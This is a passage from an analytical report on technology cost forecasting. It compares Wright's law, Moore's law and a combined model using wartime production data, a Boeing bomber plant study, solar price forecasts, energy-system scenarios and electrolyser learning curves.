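Government negotiators often used Wright's law to predict the cost of aircraft, so some contract prices may also have followed the law because the negotiators expected them to.

The 33% share attributed to time for labour hours depends on how the model is fitted. Fitting it to levels instead of monthly changes gives a time coefficient of 0.004 and an experience coefficient of 0.304, which would put the share of time at about 6%. Using the previous month's cumulative production, still in monthly changes, gives 0.036 and 0.109, and the share rises to more than half. Lafond and colleagues prefer monthly changes to levels because they expect a change in experience to cause a change in cost. Using the previous month's figures as instruments hardly changed their main estimates. Even so, the share varies between methods by much more than its standard error suggests.

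Prior production is another source of uncertainty, because nobody recorded how many units of each wartime product, or of similar goods, factories had made before 1940. Lafond and colleagues estimated it by category. They put earlier truck production at 4.89 million, twice the 2.45 million made during the war. For tanks they found 799 earlier units, compared with 86,333 made during the war. Experience therefore rose only about 1.5-fold for trucks during the war, but more than a hundredfold for tanks. With b = 0.055, this would have cut the cost of trucks by about 2% and of tanks by about 23%.

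The conclusions for munitions and contract prices hardly change if the earlier totals are wrong by a factor of two. If the totals are all twenty times too high, the time trend explains the entire fall in contract prices, but Lafond and colleagues consider an error that large implausible. They say the time trend accounts for at most about 70% of the fall under reasonable assumptions.

Correcting for inflation could also raise the share of time in the munitions data. It is unclear whether the handbook's costs are in current dollars. If they are, real costs fell about 0.005 a month faster than the table shows, because prices in general were rising by about 6% a year. Adjusting for this steady rise would increase a, leave b unchanged, and lift the share of time from 60% to 70% or more. Lafond and colleagues found that adding a producer price index to the regression made little difference to the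 experience coefficient.

The study had no monthly data on research spending for each product. If research lowered costs and grew with both time and production, the estimates of a and b are both too high. But much military research went into making weapons better rather than cheaper, and those improvements may even have raised unit cost.

The averages also hide wide differences between products. Lafond and colleagues fitted the model separately to the 118 labour series with at least ten values, and three of the experience coefficients were above 2 or below −2. The correlation between the coefficients estimated with and without a time trend was 0.37. That is much higher than the 0.009 Nordhaus found for his 34 industries but still low, and it fell to 0.16 when Lafond and colleagues allowed for prior production. The wartime data are therefore more informative about the average product than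 about any single product.

### A bomber plant that stopped improving

Mishina studied Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which built almost all of Boeing's B-17s. The plant delivered five B-17Es in September 1941, at an average of 142,837 labour hours per airframe. Output peaked at 362 aircraft in March 1944, and the plant then cut production. Labour hours per airframe kept falling until August, when they reached 15,316. By December, when the plant delivered 100 aircraft, they had risen 39% to 21,357. Cumulative production was still growing, so Wright's law would have forecast a slight fall in hours.

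Mishina compared three measures of experience: elapsed time, cumulative output, and the highest monthly output the plant had reached so far. Each regression also included current output and capital per worker. Elapsed time and cumulative output always increase, so models using either one underestimated the hours whenever the hours stopped falling. Only the model using record monthly output had errors with no clear pattern. In a regression that included both record and cumulative output, the coefficient for record output was 0.444 (standard error 0.113). The coefficient for cumulative output was 0.052 (standard error 0.065), so cumulative output added nothing measurable.

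Hours per airframe also depended on current output. With Mishina's coefficient of 0.285, a drop from 362 to 100 aircraft a month would raise them by about 44%, close to the actual rise.

Mishina calls this "learning by stretching". Boeing had designed the plant for 75 aircraft a month. The number of production workers peaked in February 1942, and almost all the new equipment was in place by the end of that year. Many skilled men left, and people with no factory experience replaced them. The improvement after 1942 came mainly from better coordination. Managers divided the assembly work into smaller sections, controlled the flow of parts more tightly and reduced the number of parts that needed reworking. The time an aircraft spent in the plant fell from about a month and a half in late 1942 to about half a month in 1944. In Mishina's account, each record rate of output forced the managers to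 reorganise, while repeating an old rate taught them little.

Wright's law and Mishina's model give different forecasts for a buyer who places steady orders. Suppose a factory makes 100 units a month for four years. Under Wright's law with an exponent of 0.3, unit cost falls 19% over the last two years because cumulative production doubles, while under Mishina's model it does not change.

This evidence depends on only nine months of data. While the plant was expanding, its record monthly output was nearly always the same as its current output, with a correlation of 0.996, so the data could not separate their effects. Only the cutback from April to December 1944 separates them, and in April 1944 Boeing began converting the plant to make a larger bomber, the B-29. Mishina accepts that confusion from the conversion could have hidden further learning. Lafond and colleagues, whose data include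 B-17s and many other aircraft, say the finding does not generalise. The effect of current output in their labour data is at most 0.036, about an eighth of Mishina's figure.

Experience may also lose value over time. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found that a commercial aircraft maker's unit cost did not always decline as cumulative production rose, and that a model with this loss of experience fitted the data. Lafond and colleagues applied the same idea to their labour series, assuming that a fixed fraction of experience survives each month. The best fit was 91%, which leaves about a third after a year, and it raised the share of the decline attributed to time from 33% to 46%. The fit was only slightly better than without forgetting.

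Forgetting changes the forecast for a cutback. If 9% of experience is lost each month and output is constant, experience levels off at about eleven months' worth of output. If b = 0.2, halving output eventually halves this experience and raises cost by about 15%. Over a long period, Wright's law with forgetting therefore behaves like Goddard's law.

### Machines in the shipyards

Fast growth in output also tends to come with investment. *New Evidence for an Old Case Study* finds that at the Calship yard, which built Liberty ships, learning explained almost nothing beyond what investment, new production methods and other changes explained.

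This is a particular problem for the labour-hours data. Labour per unit can fall because a factory buys more machines, even if total cost hardly changes. Lafond and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why labour hours fell more than seven times as fast as unit costs or contract prices. The other possible reason is that aircraft, which improved quickly, make up most of the labour series. Either way, the experience coefficient of 0.217 is probably too high for unit cost. The figures of 0.055 and 0.106 are a better guide because they come from cost and price data.

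At the Boeing plant Mishina studied, labour hours kept falling for more than a year after nearly all the equipment was in place, so investment cannot fully explain the fall at every site. Part of the fall at both sites came from better methods, which neither cumulative production nor the calendar measures directly.

### Progress without production

If cost can fall without production, the time coefficient must sometimes be positive. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly before commercial production. The gains came from research that created new materials, changed manufacturing processes or made features smaller. Funk later wrote in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* that new materials enabled most of the rapid improvement.

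In the combined model, a accounts for all of this progress because cumulative production did not grow. Wright's law cannot give a forecast when Z is zero. But Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved, so their work does not show how often such progress occurs. It also does not show that time alone brings progress. Research caused the improvement, which might have stopped if the funding had stopped.

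Evidence on products already in use is less direct. Magee and co-authors found steady declines in cost where experience had not grown exponentially, which suggests that b is small, but costs could also appear to fall steadily with a fairly large b. In the earlier example with a = 0.05 and b = 1/6, if the growth of cumulative production slows from 0.30 to 0.10 a year, the fall in log cost slows from 0.10 to 0.067 a year. Technologies that improve at about this speed typically have yearly shocks of about 0.10. If we compare the ten years before the slowdown with the ten years after it, the estimated change therefore has a standard error of 0.045. This is larger than the change itself, 0.033, so the decline would still look like one straight line on a chart.

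### What carries over to other products

The share of the cost decline due to time is a/(a + b·g), where g is the annual growth in ln Z, so it depends on how fast cumulative production grows. In the contract data, ln Z grew by 0.42 a year, and time and production each accounted for about half of the decline. With the same coefficients, time would account for about 80% of the decline for a product whose ln Z grows by only 0.10 a year. The even split therefore does not apply directly to other products, even if the coefficients do.

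Even the coefficients may not carry over. Factories made most wartime goods in large numbers to fixed designs, while products such as solar panels and chips go through many generations. Experience with one design may help less with the next, as Irwin and Klenow found for DRAM, but new designs also bring improvements that a fixed design cannot. Wartime incentives were also unusual. The government renegotiated contracts after the fact and held profits to roughly 5–13% of cost, so manufacturers had little to gain from cutting costs, apart from the hope of more orders. With a stronger incentive, they might have learned more from the same production.

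It is also unclear what the wartime time trend measured. Lafond and colleagues intended it to capture improvement from outside a product's own production, such as general progress in the economy. But according to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to all the labour and capital used) fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, even as munitions became cheaper. The trend of about 5% a year in the munitions data therefore probably reflects things arms makers had in common, such as new plants, government research or experience shared between firms. A peacetime industry without them might have a smaller *a*.

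The estimates still narrow the range for b. A government that doubled the cumulative production of an average wartime product would have cut its unit cost by about 4–7%, not the 20% that people often quote for Wright's law. Lafond and colleagues advise policymakers to check first whether a product's cost has fallen as its experience grew. This check is too easy to pass if production has grown steadily, so a history with an abrupt change in production would be more useful.

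## How have published forecasts turned out, and which model suits which question?

Forecasts of solar costs from Moore's and Wright's laws have done well so far, and much better than the energy models of the same years. Where they missed, costs mostly fell faster than forecast. But the record is short, and most of it comes from one sector during a long run of steady growth, when the two laws give similar forecasts. The choice between them matters more for forecasts of years after solar growth slows, and for decisions that would change production.

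### Solar electricity in 2020

Nagy and colleagues forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The usual measure is the levelized cost, which spreads the expense of building and running a plant over all the electricity it produces.

Two other figures allow a rough check. Farmer and Lafond use a global levelized cost of 17.7 cents for 2013, and Way and colleagues report that the cost of building solar systems fell 15% a year between 2010 and 2020. If the cost of electricity fell at the same pace from 2013, it reached 17.7 × 0.85^7, or about 5.7 cents, in 2020.

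The near match with 6 cents makes the forecast look a little more accurate than it was. Nagy and colleagues estimate that electricity from large plants costs about two thirds as much as electricity from home systems. If the 17.7 cents mostly reflects large plants, the equivalent cost for home systems in 2020 is about 8.5 cents, 40% above the forecast but still inside the range.

The method Nagy and colleagues used also suited this case because solar costs had risen before 2009 as materials became expensive, leaving the last price in the data well above the long-run trend. By starting from the fitted line, they in effect assumed that the rise would reverse. A random walk with the same drift, usually the more accurate method, would have forecast a higher cost for 2020.

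Their other forecast, 2 cents in 2030, cannot be checked yet. To reach it, cost would have to fall by about 10% a year from 5.7 cents in 2020, or by 13.5% a year from 8.5 cents.

### Solar modules from 2013

Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar panels, or modules, in dollars per peak watt. This is the price of enough panel to generate one watt in full sunlight. Unlike the cost per kilowatt-hour, it excludes installation, wiring and other equipment.

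The forecasts started from $0.82 in 2013, with a drift of −0.10 a year, a volatility of 0.15 and θ = 0.63. The table gives them in 2013 dollars.

| Year | Median | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.41 | $0.13 to $1.27 |
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.05 to $1.23 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

The forecast gives about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 will be above its 2013 level. The range is wide partly because module prices moved far from their trend in the early 2000s, which raised the estimated volatility.

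If module prices fell by 15% a year from 2013, as system costs did over the decade to 2020, they reached about $0.26 in 2020. The true figure was probably lower, because the other costs of a solar system had been falling more slowly than module prices, according to Farmer and Lafond. The median forecast was therefore too high by a factor of at least about 1.6. That error is about three quarters of a standard deviation, well inside the forecast range.

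The low end of the range for 2025 is 5 cents in 2013 dollars. A price of 10 cents would be about 1.1 standard deviations below the median, and under the model the probability of a price that low or lower is about one in seven.

Lafond and colleagues forecast solar module prices to 2025 with both Moore's law and Wright's law. The two forecasts were nearly identical because they assumed that cumulative production would keep growing at its past rate. According to Wagenvoort's thesis, solar growth is still almost indistinguishable from noisy exponential growth, so that assumption has held up better than the slowdown many experts expected. But because growth has stayed so close to exponential, solar prices have provided no real test of one law against the other.

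### Energy models and experts

Integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate, provide much of the cost information behind climate policy. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from these models of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall each year between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, while the actual fall was 15% a year.

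Over ten years, a fall of 2.6% a year leaves cost at 77% of its starting level, 6% leaves it at 54%, and the actual 15% leaves it at 20%. Even the most optimistic projection therefore ended at more than two and a half times the actual cost. In Way and colleagues' comparison, a 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs that used a simple version of Wright's law was far more accurate than any projection from these models or from the International Energy Agency.

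Many of the models contain Wright's law too, but modellers combine it with limits on how fast a technology can spread and with floor costs, below which costs are assumed never to fall. Solar costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence for floor costs. All these limits push the results towards less solar power and higher costs. The teams behind the models call their results projections, not forecasts, because each depends on a scenario. Some of the error therefore comes from the assumed deployment rather than from the relation between deployment and cost. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 data set, recent studies still find many projections too pessimistic for solar panels and batteries.

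Experts have underestimated costs as well as overestimated them. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear power costs that were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of experts and models in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared forecasts from various past years for six technologies (nuclear power, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar modules and two types of electrolyser) with the costs observed in 2019. The forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws had ranges that contained the 2019 cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and medians that were closer to it.

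Every method underestimated progress, probably because policies and market forces changed the structure of the energy sector and sped up the adoption of clean technologies, according to Meng and colleagues. Such change would affect several of the six technologies at once, so the six misses are not independent evidence. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from CMCC, a climate research centre that took part in the study, the team also warns that the results come from a particular period and from correlated technologies.

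The 2030 forecasts covered ten technologies. The experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which is not a good sign because the experts' ranges had already missed more often in 2019. The models gave lower costs than the experts for modular technologies, which factories make in many identical units, and higher costs for less modular ones.

### Deployment scenarios and the cost of the energy system

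Way and colleagues present three scenarios for the whole energy system from 2021 to 2070. The world stops using fossil fuels by around 2050 in the Fast Transition and by around 2070 in the Slow Transition. In the No Transition, the energy system stays much as it is for decades. All three scenarios supply the same energy services, which grow by 2% a year.

The forecasts for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers put each scenario's production into a random-walk version of Wright's law. Fossil fuels needed a different model because their inflation-adjusted prices are about the same as 140 years ago. In that model, prices wander but tend to return to their long-run average. Simulating many cost paths for every technology and adding up the spending gives a distribution of total cost for each scenario.

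The Fast Transition is about $514 billion cheaper than No Transition in 2050. Over the whole period, the expected saving is about $12 trillion with a discount rate of 1.4% and about $5 trillion with 5%, and the chance that the Fast Transition is cheaper is about 80%. These figures leave out any benefit from less climate change. A scenario that relies mainly on nuclear power is about $25 trillion more expensive than No Transition at the 1.4% rate.

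Individual costs remain very uncertain. In the Fast Transition scenario, the 95% range for solar electricity in 2050 is roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. If solar turned out to be expensive, the world would presumably use something else, but the simulation keeps the energy mix fixed, so it probably overstates total costs in such cases.

The result could also depend on the assumption that building more solar panels makes them cheaper, so Way and colleagues repeated the calculations with Moore's law and reached similar conclusions. Under Moore's law, solar costs fall equally fast in all three scenarios, so the Fast Transition saves money only because the world switches to cheap energy sooner. The switch therefore saves money even without that assumption, although the amount saved might depend on it.

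### Forecasting production

Way and colleagues chose their scenarios and made no claim about which was likely. Wagenvoort and colleagues have done the most to supply an actual forecast of production. They collected growth histories for 120 mature technologies and looked for one S-shaped curve that fits them all. In the curve they chose, the growth rate declines as the technology spreads:

growth rate = g0·(1 − (Y/L)^(2/3))

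Here Y is the technology's current level of use, L is its final level, and g0 is its growth rate at the start. With an exponent of 1 instead of 2/3, this would be the logistic curve, the best-known S-curve. At half the final level, the growth rate has fallen to 37% of its starting value on this curve, compared with 50% on the logistic curve. With each technology rescaled to the same size and speed, the curve explained 93% of the variation.

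They then tested it by hindcasting 68 technologies with enough early data, forecasting the rest of each curve from the point where the technology had reached 5% of its final level. The typical error stayed below a factor of two, in some cases for up to a century ahead. The logistic curve did somewhat worse, and the Gompertz curve, another common choice, gave forecasts that were systematically too low. The team widened its forecast ranges because they were a little too narrow at the top.

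These tests are less strict than they look. The team chose the exponent of 2/3 and the amount of widening using the same 120 technologies. Each of these had reached at least 80% of its final level, so the collection could not include a technology that stalled early. Solar power, already in use worldwide, resembles these technologies more than a new invention does.

Their forecast for solar in 2050 ranges from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, with a median of about 85. The range is so wide because early growth gives little information about the final level. In Wagenvoort's thesis, which has a similar median, solar is now between 0.3% and 14% of its final level. By the formula, growth would be at 98% of its starting rate if solar is at 0.3%, and at 73% if it is at 14%. Yearly growth is too noisy to show the difference clearly.

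### From a production range to a cost in 2050

Suppose a forecaster wants the price of solar modules in 2050 as a share of the 2024 price. Solar panels supplied 1.9 petawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. Most of the panels ever made are still in use, so cumulative production should grow by roughly the same factor as yearly output. Many panels will have been replaced by 2050, so cumulative production will be somewhat higher than this and the Wright's law price somewhat lower. The table uses the values that Lafond and colleagues fitted for modules, m = 0.121 and w = 0.38. The combined model attributes half of the past price decline to time and half to production, so a = 0.061 and b = 0.19.

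| Solar output in 2050 (petawatt-hours) | Growth from 2024 | Moore's law | Combined model | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9.5-fold | 4% | 13% | 43% |
| 85 | 45-fold | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| 290 | 153-fold | 4% | 8% | 15% |

The choice of law affects the forecast price here more than the uncertainty about production does. At the median output, the Wright's law price is more than five times the Moore's law price, whereas varying output across its range changes the Wright's law price by a factor of only 2.9. Even at the highest output in the range, the Wright's law price is about three and a half times the Moore's law price, because log output would grow by an average of 0.19 a year, well below the past rate of 0.32.

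Low deployment assumptions, like those in older forecasts, would raise the forecast price much further. The typical scenario in the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has solar generating 7.7 petawatt-hours in 2050. With that figure, Wright's law puts the module price at 59% of its 2024 level. A model with a reasonable learning rate can therefore still forecast expensive solar power if its production figure is too low.

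Moore's law and Wright's law diverge only gradually. On the S-curve of Wagenvoort and colleagues, growth drops to half its starting rate at 35% of the final level. If solar is now at about 2% of its final level, the thesis's median, output has to rise about 16-fold to reach that point. For forecasts a few years ahead, the two laws still give similar prices.

### One product, several learning curves

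To use Wright's law, a forecaster must also decide whose production counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) works through this choice for electrolysers. A hydrogen plant's cost has three main parts: the stack, which splits the water; the balance of plant, meaning compressors, tanks and other supporting equipment; and engineering, procurement and construction.

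The two main kinds of electrolyser stack are alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM). Alkaline stacks use cheap materials such as nickel, and because the chemical industry has used them for a long time, the world has about 22.6 gigawatts of them. PEM stacks need platinum, iridium and different factories, and the world has only about 1.1 gigawatts. Building another 1.1 gigawatts of PEM stacks would double the total on their learning curve if they have their own, but would add only about 5% if both kinds share one.

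With a learning rate of 20%, cutting the cost of PEM stacks from $600 to $300 per kilowatt takes about $60 billion of spending on stacks under the shared curve and about $3 billion under the separate one. Reaching $100 per kilowatt takes $890 billion and 6,180 gigawatts under the shared curve, and $41 billion and 287 gigawatts under the separate one.

However, Atouife and Jenkins exaggerate the contrast by using the same learning rate in both cases. A fitted exponent is m/g, so it depends on which total the researcher counts. If the world adds 100 gigawatts, half of it PEM, the shared total rises about 5-fold and the PEM total about 46-fold. A 20% learning rate then cuts cost by 41% on the shared curve and by 71% on the PEM curve. A learning rate of about 9% would give the same 41% fall on the PEM curve. A learning rate estimated from one total will therefore give the wrong answer when applied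 to another.

The other two parts of the cost make up most of the spending on a plant, and reducing them may depend on local experience. Building work depends on local labour, permits and regulations, so experience in China may do little to lower the cost of a project in Texas. Supporting equipment is more standard, and its designs can spread between countries. With a 10% learning rate for both, cutting these costs to $1,000 per kilowatt in the United States takes about 54 gigawatts of American plants if learning is local. If learning is global, the same cut takes about 189 gigawatts worldwide, but other countries can build most of that capacity.

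Together, these choices change the forecast cost of American hydrogen by up to about $0.75 per kilogram, compared with a cost of about $1 for hydrogen from natural gas. Atouife and Jenkins did not test the alternatives against past costs, so their results show how much the choice matters but not which version is right. Trade policy can affect which version is right, since export controls and local-content rules can stop knowledge from spreading.

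### Matching the model to the question

Before choosing between the laws, a forecaster should check that the product's cost has been falling. Way and colleagues think that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation, and that some, like nuclear power, have become more expensive. Neither law helps much with these technologies. For oil, coal and gas prices, a forecaster should use a model in which price returns to its average.

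Moore's law suits forecasts of cost at a future date if production keeps growing as before, because it needs only past costs and forecasts almost as well as Wright's law. Once the market begins to fill up, production growth slows and Moore's law is no longer a business-as-usual forecast. For solar modules in 2050, it would be better to show the results of both laws, or of the combined model, for a range of production levels.

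Only Wright's law and the combined model can forecast the effect of a policy that raises production. If a subsidy doubled the cumulative production of solar modules by some date, Wright's law with w = 0.38 would forecast a price 23% lower than without the subsidy, and the combined model with b = 0.19 would forecast a price 12% lower.

This assumes that experience causes cost to fall. Lafond and colleagues accept that the correlation is well established but stress that "the causal relationship is not". Way and colleagues say that experience does not directly cause the decline, and that they use it because it is easy to measure and correlates with direct causes such as research. They prefer Wright's law because it fits the intuition that more effort brings more progress. That is a reason to try Wright's law, but not evidence that a subsidy would work. The wartime data are better evidence, and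 they suggest an effect much smaller than 23%.

A practical response is to evaluate the decision under both laws, as Way and colleagues did. If a policy is worthwhile even under Moore's law, it matters less whether production causes costs to fall. If it is worthwhile only under Wright's law, the case for it depends on a learning effect that should be estimated separately.

The S-curve forecasts cannot replace this step. According to Wagenvoort's thesis, they cannot predict the result of a policy change because they are not conditional on one. Past subsidies also helped to produce the growth that the curve extends, so the forecast does not show what would happen without support. Adding the full effect of a continued subsidy to the forecast would count part of that effect twice.

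**A new product with little data.** With only a few years of costs, neither law gives a useful estimate from the product's own history. Way and colleagues found that the short, volatile record for PEM electrolysers made forecasts less accurate, although the wide forecast ranges allowed for this. One alternative is to ask experts about a technology's characteristics instead of its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and co-authors (2024), who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each project has to be customised. They then matched the ratings to learning rates from existing technologies of the same type. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Wide ranges are more likely to overlap with actual costs, so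 this result is better evidence that the method avoids overconfidence than that it is precise.

For such products, Atouife and Jenkins recommend trying several learning structures. A company choosing between alkaline and PEM stacks needs a separate curve for each type. A government considering tariffs needs one for each region. A single worldwide curve suits a standardized, freely traded product, such as solar modules before trade barriers grew.
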